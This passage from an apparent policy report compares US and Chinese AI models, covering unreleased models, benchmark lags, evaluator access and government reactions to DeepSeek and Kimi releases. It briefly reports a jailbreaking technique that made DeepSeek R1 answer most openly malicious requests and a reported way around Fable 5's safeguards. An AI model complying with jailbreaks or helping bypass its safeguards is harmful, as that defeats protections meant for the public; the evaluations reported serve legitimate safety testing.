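Leaderboards can rank only models that outsiders can use. Companies also have models that only their staff or a few partners can use, and some weaken a model before they release it, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Armies and intelligence agencies have their own systems and publish very little about them. If one country holds back more than the other, the lag between their released models is a poor guide to the lag between their best ones, even if every published score is accurate.

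### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic let its staff use an early version widely from 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, but offered it only to organisations that maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. It wanted defenders to have the model first because Mythos Preview could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and write attacks that exploited them.

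Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview but published a system card of more than 200 pages, and METR and Epoch AI had both tested the model before the announcement. CAISI also tested it, with its system-level safeguards off, and included the results in the July report on GLM-5.2. Mythos Preview scored 57 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 21 percent for GLM-5.2. But GPT-5.5, which was on general sale, beat it by 71 percent to 66 on the security puzzles of CTF-Archive-Diamond and came within about two points of it on PortBench. Judging by these tests, ordinary customers were mainly missing Mythos Preview's greater skill at turning software flaws into attacks.

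Between 24 February and 7 April, however, no leaderboard included the model, though Anthropic was already benefiting from it. Technical staff estimated in a survey that the model made them about four times as productive, but the company thinks its overall rate of progress less than doubled. A company can therefore use a model to help build its successor before any foreign government has seen a score for the original.

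### How long a Chinese model would need to match it

scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on the ECI, compared with about 155.5 for Kimi K3. K3's backward-looking lag on that index, 4.4 to 5.3 months, doesn't depend on Mythos Preview at all, because K3's level falls between those of two older American models. The forward-looking lag depends on it entirely. To estimate it, scaling01 extended the trend of the best Chinese models until it reached 161, and then did the same for Moonshot and Z.ai separately. The ranges in brackets are 90 percent ranges.

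| Trend line | Date it reaches 161 | Months after Mythos Preview's announcement | Months after Kimi K3's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models | 7 March 2027 | 11.0 (8.7 to 14.4) | 7.7 (5.4 to 11.1) |
| Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 8.6 (7.1 to 10.6) | 5.3 (3.7 to 7.3) |
| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 8.8 (6.6 to 12.5) | 5.5 (3.3 to 9.2) |

scaling01 counts from the announcement, which makes the forward-looking lag about 11 months, or roughly twice the backward-looking one. Part of the difference is just a matter of when the count starts. K3 came out 100 days after the announcement, so more than three of the 11 months had already passed. A government that wanted to know in July how much longer the American lead would last should have counted from July, and the answer would have been just under eight months.

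The two countries also improve at different speeds. If the leader is *G* points ahead and gains *a* points a year, while the follower gains *b* points a year, then in years

backward-looking lag = *G* / *a*

forward-looking lag = *G* / *b*

A gap measured in months is the same looking back and looking forward only if both sides improve at the same rate. scaling01 puts Anthropic's rate at 18.1 ECI points a year without Mythos Preview, and Moonshot's at 13.8. At those rates, a gap of 5.5 points means that Anthropic reached Moonshot's current level 3.6 months ago and that Moonshot would reach Anthropic's current level in 4.8 months. Including Mythos Preview raises Anthropic's rate to 25 points a year, so one estimated score greatly affects how fast the United States seems to be improving.

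That score is uncertain because scaling01 converted it from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which relies mostly on internal tests. Anthropic warns that its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's, because only a few tests and models link the two scales. Most of the tests were also too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely. But scaling01 reports an ECI of 160 for Claude Fable 5, a similar model that Anthropic released in June, so 161 is at least plausible.

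The ranges in the table understate the uncertainty because they are calculated as if Mythos Preview scored exactly 161. scaling01's 90 percent range for the model is 158 to 166. At Moonshot's rate of improvement, a Chinese model needs about 26 days to gain one point, so a true score of 158 would bring the catch-up date forward by two and a half months, and a true score of 166 would delay it by more than four. Counting from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff began using an early version, would add six weeks to the 11 months.

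Forecasts from trend lines also hold only if progress continues at its past rate. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more computing power spent on the last stage of training, so Moonshot substantially improved its best model in three months without building a new one from scratch.

China may be ahead of the projection. In Raschka's December comparison, the first American model to match K3.1 Pro was Claude Fable 5.1, from September, so K3.1 Pro presumably scores higher than Fable 5. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October, six and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and a day before the earliest date in any of scaling01's ranges. But Raschka used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, and Chinese models have done better on the firm's Intelligence Index than on the ECI. Testing the projection properly would require an ECI score for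 K3.1 Pro.

### Models that never leave the building

Some models may never reach even selected partners. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They told her that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. People inside the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, or even whether to train new ones.

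Her sources are anonymous and the article contains no test scores, so nobody can convert "far more powerful" into ECI points or months. But some public evidence supports the claim. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. These proofs are strong evidence of ability in mathematics, but weaker evidence of ability in other areas, such as biology or cyberattacks.

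OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even when that puts it at a disadvantage. If both companies follow through, American companies will wait longer to release their best models, and public scores will become a worse guide to American capabilities.

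Military and intelligence systems are even harder to assess. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* observes that private firms, not governments, have driven the development of frontier AI. It is therefore unlikely, though not impossible, that either country's armed forces have secretly trained a much better general-purpose model than the companies have. They are more likely to adapt a commercial or open-weight model by adding secret data and tools. A foreign government that knew the original model could learn something from that model's public scores, but not how well the finished system finds targets or breaks into networks.

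### Abilities blocked or removed

A public model may also be weaker than the one its developer trained. In June, Anthropic released a new model in two forms with the same weights. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5 went to trusted partners, and Fable 5 went on general sale with extra classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests. When they detect a cybersecurity task, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Other classifiers screen for requests about biology, chemistry and frontier AI development, and for attempts to copy the model by training on its answers.

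A cyber score for Fable 5 is therefore mostly a score for Opus 4.8. CAISI measured Opus 4.8 at 38 percent on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview at 57 percent, and Anthropic considers Mythos 5 modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks. An ordinary customer who ran ExploitBench on Fable 5 would probably get a score near 38 percent, even though the model's weights are capable of 57 percent or more. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have broadly similar scores where the classifiers don't interfere, so the distortion is limited to a few fields, but a rival government would care about those fields most.

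Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot left material related to cyberattacks out of training so that its free model would not push the limits of what such models can do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 percent. The released version still did much better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3 percent.

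The cut was large enough to change how Moonshot ranked against DeepSeek. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test, above the released K3.1 Pro and below the version Moonshot held back. A ranking based on published models would put DeepSeek first at hacking, although Moonshot had trained the stronger model. Moonshot reported these figures itself, but it had little to gain by revealing that it had a better hacking model than the one it released.

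Anthropic can turn off its classifiers for a government tester, as it did for CAISI, but K3.1 Pro lacks training that no setting can restore. Someone with the weights could perhaps restore it by training the model further, but a tester who only ran the model would never see the 90.5 percent.

### Who can test whose models

American testers can examine Chinese models much more closely than Chinese testers can examine American ones. For its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers, so the developer, Z.ai, had no record of what CAISI asked. CAISI can repeat the tests on exactly the same model next year, and could retrain it to see what else it can do.

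A Chinese laboratory that wants to test a closed American model must send its questions to a server run by an American company or one of its partners. OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in July 2024. Anthropic doesn't serve China either, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies more than half owned by Chinese companies, wherever they operate. Chinese developers can evidently get round these limits to some extent, since DeepSeek and Moonshot both publish results for American models. But they normally reach the public version, with its safeguards on. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, so it could see which questions a foreign tester had asked.

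A US government order can also shut down a service altogether. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order the company received on 12 June, three days after it released Fable 5. The order barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who worked for Anthropic. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the Commerce Department had used national security export controls, and a US official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the department had sent the order.

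Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order, so much of what the public knows about the reasons for it comes from Anthropic. The company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the technique had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Thomas and colleagues describe a wider American concern that military intelligence in China or Russia could misuse such models. On 30 June, Anthropic announced the department had lifted the controls. According to DW, the company had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively.

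Fable 5 was therefore unavailable for 19 days, so public leaderboards could not run new tests on it. The order also applied to citizens of friendly countries, although Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. China could not withdraw GLM-5.2 in this way, because everyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them.

The American advantage will shrink if Chinese companies stop releasing the weights of their best models. In November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights and claimed it rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Leaderboard operators can still test such models through their paid services, as Epoch AI already does with Qwen3-Max.

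CAISI would lose more if Chinese models were closed, and access would become more equal only because American testers could see less. TechInformed reports that the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 before releasing its weights had already limited the joint British and American tests. With a closed model such as Qwen4-Max, the developer could also log the questions, change the model between tests or refuse to serve a US government agency.

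A closed Chinese model isn't necessarily better than the open ones. In May 2026, Epoch gave Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max preview an ECI of 150.2 and the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on the same day in April, 151.6. Developers have also become slower to release open weights. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it evaluated the model's safety with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

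### What domestic rules disclose

Some laws require developers to report on models before release, but they give most of the information to their own government or to a regulator in a market where they sell.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers unreleased models most directly. Its strictest duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. They must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models in internal use, and a report on each new frontier model when they deploy it. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries under the state's records law. A summary could cover a model like Mythos Preview weeks before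 its announcement, but it would describe risks and might not include any benchmark scores.

The European Union's AI Act can apply while a model is still in training. A developer that plans to offer a model in Europe must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its training will exceed 10^25 operations. Epoch's rough estimates put Qwen3-Max above that threshold, at 1.5 × 10^25, and Kimi K2.5 below it, at 5.8 × 10^24. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also send the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on a model's capabilities and risks by the time the model goes on sale, and the Office keeps these reports confidential. Neither requirement generally applies to a model that a company keeps for its own use and never offers in Europe.

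Chinese registration reveals even less. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The administration publishes the names of registered services and their providers. But the assessments mainly cover illegal or politically sensitive content, and the rules exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public. Asia Society says that Beijing has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models, so the Chinese government may not know much about its own companies' unreleased models. It would learn more under the tiered policy that Cheung and Wang describe, which includes a security review before release, but foreigners would learn nothing.

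According to Asia Society, a US executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. Security agencies, working with CAISI, then measure the models' cyber abilities on a benchmark that is classified because publishing its thresholds could reveal something about American cyber operations. Since April 2024, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency has also been testing Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting to see whether they could help someone build nuclear or radiological weapons. Washington therefore has results that it doesn't share with Beijing about the dangers of American models that Beijing would most want to understand.

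Administration officials also reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing evaluations while the order took effect. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 report on 8 July and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 two weeks later, so the pause was either short or didn't apply to reports on Chinese models.

### How long a company can hold back

A defender of public scores could answer that no company can afford to hide a good model for long, though nobody seems to have made this argument in detail about the United States and China. Frontier models cost a great deal to train, rivals match them within months, and a model brings in no sales until customers can use it in some form. The employees who spoke to Mills worry that this pressure will lead executives to choose profits over safety. Anthropic is also now a listed company.

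The known dates give this argument some support. By Epoch's dates, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it 117 days later, on 16 April 2025. Its staff must have had the model before the announcement, so the full delay was longer. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, 105 days after its staff began using Mythos Preview, which has roughly the same general ability. OpenAI was faster, releasing GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, 58 days after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. Epoch gives GPT-5.5 Pro an ECI of 159.4, close to scaling01's estimate of 161 for Mythos Preview.

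Public models reached Mythos Preview's general level after two to three and a half months. Although short for a treaty, that delay is long compared with the lags between the two countries, several of which are only three to six months.

Chinese companies also use their models before they release them, so the hidden American lead isn't simply added to the public one. If American companies hold a model for *h* months before release and Chinese companies hold one of equal ability for *k* months, then

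lag between internal models = lag between released models + *h* − *k*

If the public lag is three months, and American companies wait three and a half months to release a model while Chinese companies wait one, the internal lag would be five and a half months. If both sides waited equally long, the internal lag would also be three months. The Chinese delay is a guess, because Moonshot doesn't appear to have said when its staff first used Kimi K3. scaling01 suggests that American companies' more thorough safety testing could add about a month to the gap.

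The argument is weaker for dangerous abilities. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it still kept the cyber skills of Mythos Preview off general sale, using classifiers designed for that purpose. Companies can also earn money from a model without releasing it. Mills describes a possible future in which they keep their best models in-house and sell products built on them for business, science and mathematics. That would satisfy shareholders, but leaderboards couldn't test those models.

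The known delays are also a biased sample, because they come only from models that companies later announced or matched with a public release. A model that Anthropic or OpenAI never releases has no release date, so it doesn't count towards the average, however long the company has used it.

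## What the DeepSeek and Kimi releases revealed, and how governments and markets reacted

Confidence-building measures are meant to reduce surprise, correct exaggerated fears and steady policy. The DeepSeek and Kimi releases were two major tests of whether informal transparency can do the same. In the winter of 2024–25, the Chinese company DeepSeek published two models, V3 and R1, with their weights and detailed papers. By the time Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, several organisations were ranking new models within days. Both releases startled Washington, but good information about K3 was available much sooner after its release than it had been for DeepSeek's models.

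### DeepSeek V3 and R1

DeepSeek put V3's weights online on 26 December 2024. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 performed about as well as two of the best-known American models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and cost only $5.576 million to train. Readers could also learn that December that DeepSeek was developing R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, because the report described using R1 models to teach V3 to reason.

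DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and presented it as a rival to o1, OpenAI's best reasoning model on sale at the time. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports scores of 79.8 percent on a 2024 American mathematics competition and 71.5 percent on the science test GPQA Diamond. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent on Monday 27 January, a week after the release of R1 and 32 days after that of DeepSeek's earlier model, V3. The Edge Singapore put the loss at $589 billion, the largest any company had suffered in one day on the US stock market and more than twice the previous record. Fortune (2025) reported that shares in the chip companies Broadcom and TSMC also fell steeply.

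The market was therefore reacting partly to month-old news. One likely reason for the delay is that few people read technical reports, but anyone could try R1 in DeepSeek's free phone app, which had topped Apple's American download chart by the day of the sell-off. The fear that cheap Chinese models would destroy the demand for chips evidently didn't last, since Nvidia's shares rose about 9 percent the day after the sell-off, and in July 2025 it became the first company to be worth $4 trillion.

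R1 was slightly behind the frontier. In Epoch AI's data from December 2025, R1 has an ECI of 139.3 and o1 has 142.3, with error ranges that overlap slightly. When R1 came out, o1 had been available for 46 days and the next-best American model, o1-mini, for 130 days, so R1 was between one and a half and just over four months behind. OpenAI had also announced a much stronger model, o3, a month before R1's release.

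V3 has an ECI of 136.5, about the same as o1-mini and less than three points below R1. Epoch gives the December version and an improved version from March 2025 the same score, so the original may have been a little weaker. Even so, much of DeepSeek's progress was visible before R1. But nobody had these scores in January 2025, because Epoch didn't launch the index until that October. People had Arena's votes, a few independent tests and DeepSeek's own tables.

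### The cost figure and what outsiders could check

The $5.576 million is an estimate of what it would cost to rent the chips for V3's training run. DeepSeek counted 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips and assumed a rent of $2 an hour. It states in its report that the total leaves out earlier research and trial runs on the model's design and data. The total also excludes salaries, the purchase of the 2,048 chips and the training of R1, so it is not comparable to an American company's whole AI budget.

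It is fairer to compare two training runs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, about 11 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3, and got a model that was no better. Epoch AI estimates that Llama's training also took about 11 times as much computation, so DeepSeek doesn't seem to have got much more computation out of each chip-hour. V3 needed fewer operations, mainly because it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion. The saving was large, but DeepSeek had already explained it in December.

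Outsiders could check whether the figure was plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general formulas to V3's published specifications and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. A calculation like this can show that the claimed run was possible at the claimed cost, but not how many other runs DeepSeek paid for or how many chips it owned.

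The open weights were better evidence of what the models could do, because CAISI could run R1 itself. It got 72.6 percent on the science questions, slightly more than DeepSeek had claimed. On the programming test SWE-Bench Verified, it got only 25.4 percent, about half of DeepSeek's 49.2. One possible explanation is that CAISI's agent software depends on tools, which the R1 paper says the model couldn't use. CAISI's result would have been more useful to a company that wanted R1 to do programming tasks by itself.

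The weights don't show what data DeepSeek used. The R1 paper says that some web pages in V3's training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but that DeepSeek did not deliberately include such material. Nobody outside the company can confirm this by inspecting the model. The same question arose with Kimi K3.

### Washington and Beijing in 2025

DeepSeek caught many national security officials off guard, according to The Washington Times (2025). Yet the newspaper also reported that Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI said her company had told senior officials, including members of the National Security Council, that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. That estimate was only slightly too long by the ECI calculation above. The officials may have been surprised less by the lag than by the cost, and by the fact that a company under American chip controls had built the model.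 The estimate had also come from a company with an interest in being ahead.

In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official recalls that the US government's CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release. The results went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders failed to decide what to do with them, so the public debated DeepSeek without the independent test that could have helped most.

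President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry on the day of the sell-off. The Chinese government treated the company as a national success. Premier Li Qiang had invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to an economic policy meeting held the day R1 came out, and Liang was among the entrepreneurs who met Xi Jinping in February.

Both sides of the debate over export controls used DeepSeek as evidence. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* argues that V3 shows controls can't completely stop a country from developing models close to the frontier. But the same paper quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang, who said in 2024 that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Supporters could cite this complaint as evidence that the controls were having an effect. V3's scores are compatible with either view, because they don't show how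 much better the model would have been with more chips.

In April 2025, less than three months after R1's release, the Trump administration required a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. The timing doesn't prove that DeepSeek caused the restriction. The administration reversed course in July, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. The reversal seems to have had more to do with trade than with AI test results.

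### The first CAISI reports

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It compared R1, an updated R1 from May and the newer V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique (a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards), the updated R1 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek acknowledges in its R1 paper that the model can be jailbroken, but rates the model's built-in safety as comparable to GPT-4o's.

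CAISI also compared the cost of using the models. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that GPT-5-mini achieved similar results to the best DeepSeek model for 35 percent less on average. This result corrected the belief, common since January, that a model that is cheap to train must also be cheap to use.

However, the evaluation was also used to promote American AI. CAISI listed low adoption among DeepSeek's shortcomings but also warned that downloads of its models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January. In the accompanying statement, Lutnick said that DeepSeek was trailing far behind and that the results showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". V3.1 scored below GPT-5 on all eight benchmarks for which CAISI later republished its scores, but it beat gpt-oss on six and Opus 4 on three. It was far behind GPT-5 on Cybench, a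 set of computer security tasks, where it scored 40 percent and GPT-5 scored 73.5. But on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the two were less than a point apart.

CAISI's next report had a calmer tone. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and published the results in December. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes the model as the most capable from China at its release, but still behind the leading American models and only a modest improvement on V3.1. It also reports that K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on a university-run mathematics contest, scoring 93.1 percent to GPT-5's 91.8. Lutnick issued no statement. A month after its release, K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads as R1 had at the same point.

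K2 Thinking, with an ECI of about 145, was a much better model than R1, but its reception was less dramatic. It was almost seven months behind the frontier, so this is roughly what one would expect if people respond to that gap rather than to a model's absolute ability. But K2 Thinking also had far fewer users and no famous cost figure, so the lag can't be the whole explanation.

### Kimi K3

In spring 2026, a NIST page on DeepSeek V4 put the usual American lead at roughly eight months, and Axios wrote that policymakers took comfort in estimates of six to 12 months. On 16 July, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described awe among developers and alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington. The next day, Axios declared that America's commanding lead was gone.

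David Sacks, until recently President Trump's AI czar and still co-chair of his science and technology council, took the same position on the same day. In Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he called it concerning that a Chinese model had taken first place on Arena's web development leaderboard, and blamed bans on new data centres and the push to have federal agencies approve models before release. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute went further in the report that Flanders-China quoted, titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". He sounded less confident in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026), saying, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on".

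The boldest claims about K3 had already been corrected in public. Moonshot itself admitted at launch that the model still trailed, and within days the analyst scaling01 noticed that Moonshot's 35 benchmarks included no tests of cyber or biological skills and no serious mathematics. K3 was a very good model, but weaker than people who follow these scores closely had expected. scaling01 had predicted an ECI of 156 or 157, and readers had guessed 158 to 159, but Epoch's preliminary figure was 155.5.

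On 23 July, an official test by UK AISI and CAISI found K3 well behind the best American models at cyberattacks, and Lutnick used the result to declare that American AI was dominant. Within the previous week, Sacks had cited K3's position in a ranking of web pages as a sign that America could lose the race. Both results were accurate, but K3 was exceptionally good at building web pages and comparatively weak at cyberattacks, so neither result could support a claim about the models as a whole.

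Investors distinguished more between companies than they had in 2025. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) describes K3 as the latest model to rock financial markets, but the clearest loser was a Chinese company, Z.ai. Its shares had risen more than 1,100 percent by mid-July, and K3's launch sent them down 40 percent in two days, according to Fortune (2026). The fall makes sense as a response to a leaderboard, because K3 had just replaced Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at the top of the open-weight rankings. The older worry about American companies' huge spending on AI also remained. In Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026), analysts say that K3 calls that spending into question.

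Costs were also easier to judge with K3. In January 2025 the public had only DeepSeek's own figure for the cost of a training run. For K3, Artificial Analysis measured the cost of using the model, which averaged $0.95 per task, compared with $2.75 for Claude Fable 5 and $1.06 for GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 was about two-thirds cheaper than Fable but only a tenth cheaper than Sol.

### Whether the surprise was smaller

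The ECI suggests that the surprise over K3 in July 2026 had less basis than the surprise over R1 in January 2025. By its estimates, R1, which caused a stock-market panic, was one and a half to just over four months behind the frontier when it came out, while K3, which caused headlines about the end of the American lead, was roughly four and a half to five months behind. The K3 figure is preliminary, and Artificial Analysis's index put K3 much closer to the frontier.

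Knowing the usual lag did not prevent the shock and may have contributed to it. Officials who often hear that the lag is eight months can come to see it as fixed, so a new model that beats it on any leaderboard looks like a collapse of the gap. Brookings attributes the surprise over K3 to the discovery that the gap was much smaller than people had believed. Yet Epoch's published lags had ranged from four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Anyone who had kept the range in mind, rather than the average, would have found K3's score near the short end of normal.

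The clearest improvement was in how fast independent evidence arrived. CAISI's publication dates show this for four Chinese models.

| Model | Release | CAISI's published results | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 253 days |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 8 July 2026 | 22 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 days |

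The K3 result took only seven days partly because the test covered only cyber skills. The delay for R1 was also mostly political, if the former official's account is right. Still, the wait for a published government test fell from eight months in 2025 to a week in 2026.

Estimates of K3's lag moved closer together over the following weeks but never settled on one number. *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman, 2026) is an interview with Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations from about two weeks after K3's release. McGuire cited the joint assessment and thought K3 was about six months behind in cyber skills, its weak point. The assessment's text gives no figure in months, so he presumably read the six-month figure off a chart of cyber scores. He thought China was staying six to eight months behind overall. In August, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the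 House committee on competition with China, put Chinese models potentially three to six months behind (Khanna, 2026).

By the end of the summer, few analysts were saying that the US lead had vanished or that it was a year long. K3's fall in Artificial Analysis's ranking contributed to this shift. The model was third in July but ninth by mid-September, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The September ranking gave a better picture of the competition than the July headlines did.

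### What governments learned

There is good evidence that American officials use public scores. Sacks named the leaderboard that worried him. In his letter to Lutnick, Khanna gave an estimate of the lag and relied on news reports and CAISI's published assessment. In the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, recalls that people used to put China about seven months behind, which is also Epoch's average. In early 2025, OpenAI's private briefings were an important source. By mid-2026, officials and their advisers could check a company's claims against several public measures.

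Official testing is less dependable than its recent speed suggests. Khanna complained that CAISI had lost two leaders since April, one after four days, and that its latest evaluations had reportedly left out results on Chinese propaganda and censorship, which both of its 2025 reports had included. As a member of Congress, Khanna could ask the Commerce Department whether those tests would resume, but the department had no obligation to publish the results. The former official writing in Just Security argues that about $60 million a year would pay for regular evaluations of Chinese models, and that CAISI is underfunded even for its existing work.

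Much less is known about what Beijing learns from American scores. In September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of models that make it easier to find and exploit weaknesses in software. His comments don't show how the government found out about these abilities. The information could have come from Anthropic's published system cards or the British and American tests, or from Chinese intelligence or Chinese companies' own experience.

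### What governments decided

It is harder to show that scores changed anyone's decisions. Sacks responded to K3 by asking for less regulation, which Axios notes he had done for years. McGuire asked for tighter chip controls and a ban on businesses using Chinese models. The scores are unlikely to have led both of them to such different positions. Supporters of open-weight models could also find encouragement in K3. Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a letter urging Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on such models.

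Most of these people would probably have acted the same way if the scores had been different, which suggests that the scores didn't influence them. If K3 had done badly on Arena, Sacks could have said that light regulation was working, and McGuire could have said the same about chip controls.

Even the strongest case for an effect is modest. CAISI and its British counterpart tested K3 because Moonshot had released it, and they changed their usual procedure to publish quickly. The July 2025 AI Action Plan, which required CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, may have been a response to DeepSeek, since R1 had become the best-known such model six months earlier. This is a reasonable guess, but it is based only on the order of events.

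The same caution applies to Congress. Just Security's article lists the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, two bills to tighten controls on chip exports, among the possible responses to K3. But members of Congress had introduced both bills before Moonshot released the model. K3 gave the bills' supporters a new argument, but any later vote would be weak evidence that members had changed their minds.

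Governments can also use public tests to justify restrictions. The former official wants to use CAISI's results as evidence for barring American firms from hosting some Chinese models, and argues that Beijing would find it harder to dismiss bans as protectionism if published evidence supported them. That may well be right, but a government that expects a test to lead to a ban on its companies' products has little reason to find the test reassuring.

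### Whether tension fell

There is no good evidence that public scores have lowered tension between the two governments. Early signs after K3's release suggested that tension had risen. DW reported new threats from the Trump administration, on top of Bessent's talk of sanctions. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes the week after the release as an argument between Washington and Beijing about whose models the world should use. Xi had opened that argument on 17 July by saying that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", but he was speaking at China's main AI conference, which would have taken place regardless of K3.

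Much of the dispute was about how Moonshot had built K3, which leaderboards don't measure. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the company had used restricted American chips, some of them in Thailand, and had trained K3 on the outputs of Claude Fable 5, a practice called distillation. McGuire added that K3 often identifies itself as Claude. But Dean Ball of OpenAI said distillation couldn't explain K3's performance, and Kyle Chan of Brookings said the model proved that Chinese capabilities were real. More testing of K3's abilities would not have ended the argument, because benchmark scores don't distinguish abilities a company developed itself from those it copied.

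Accurate scores can strengthen the case for racing. McGuire told Froman that as long as China stays close, American politicians will find it very difficult to regulate AI in ways that would lose the country's lead, and China will cut corners on safety because it believes it can catch up. He concluded that the United States should first widen the gap and then regulate. The behavior he described is close to what the race model of Emery-Xu and colleagues predicts when two nearly equal rivals can see each other's progress. His account is an argument rather than an observation, but he was an informed adviser who had seen the public scores.

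The new dialogue on AI between the two governments went ahead after K3's release and produced agreements in September and November. The presidents had agreed to the dialogue two months before K3, when CAISI's latest published estimate still gave the United States a lead of about eight months. That timing doesn't fit well with the explanation that a narrow public gap persuaded Washington to talk because it couldn't simply win.

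## What a formal declaration would add to the public record

In agreements reached in autumn 2026, the United States and China set up regular talks on AI and promised a channel for warnings. The agreements don't oblige either government to tell the other how capable its models are. Any declaration would have to build on these agreements.

### What the two governments have agreed

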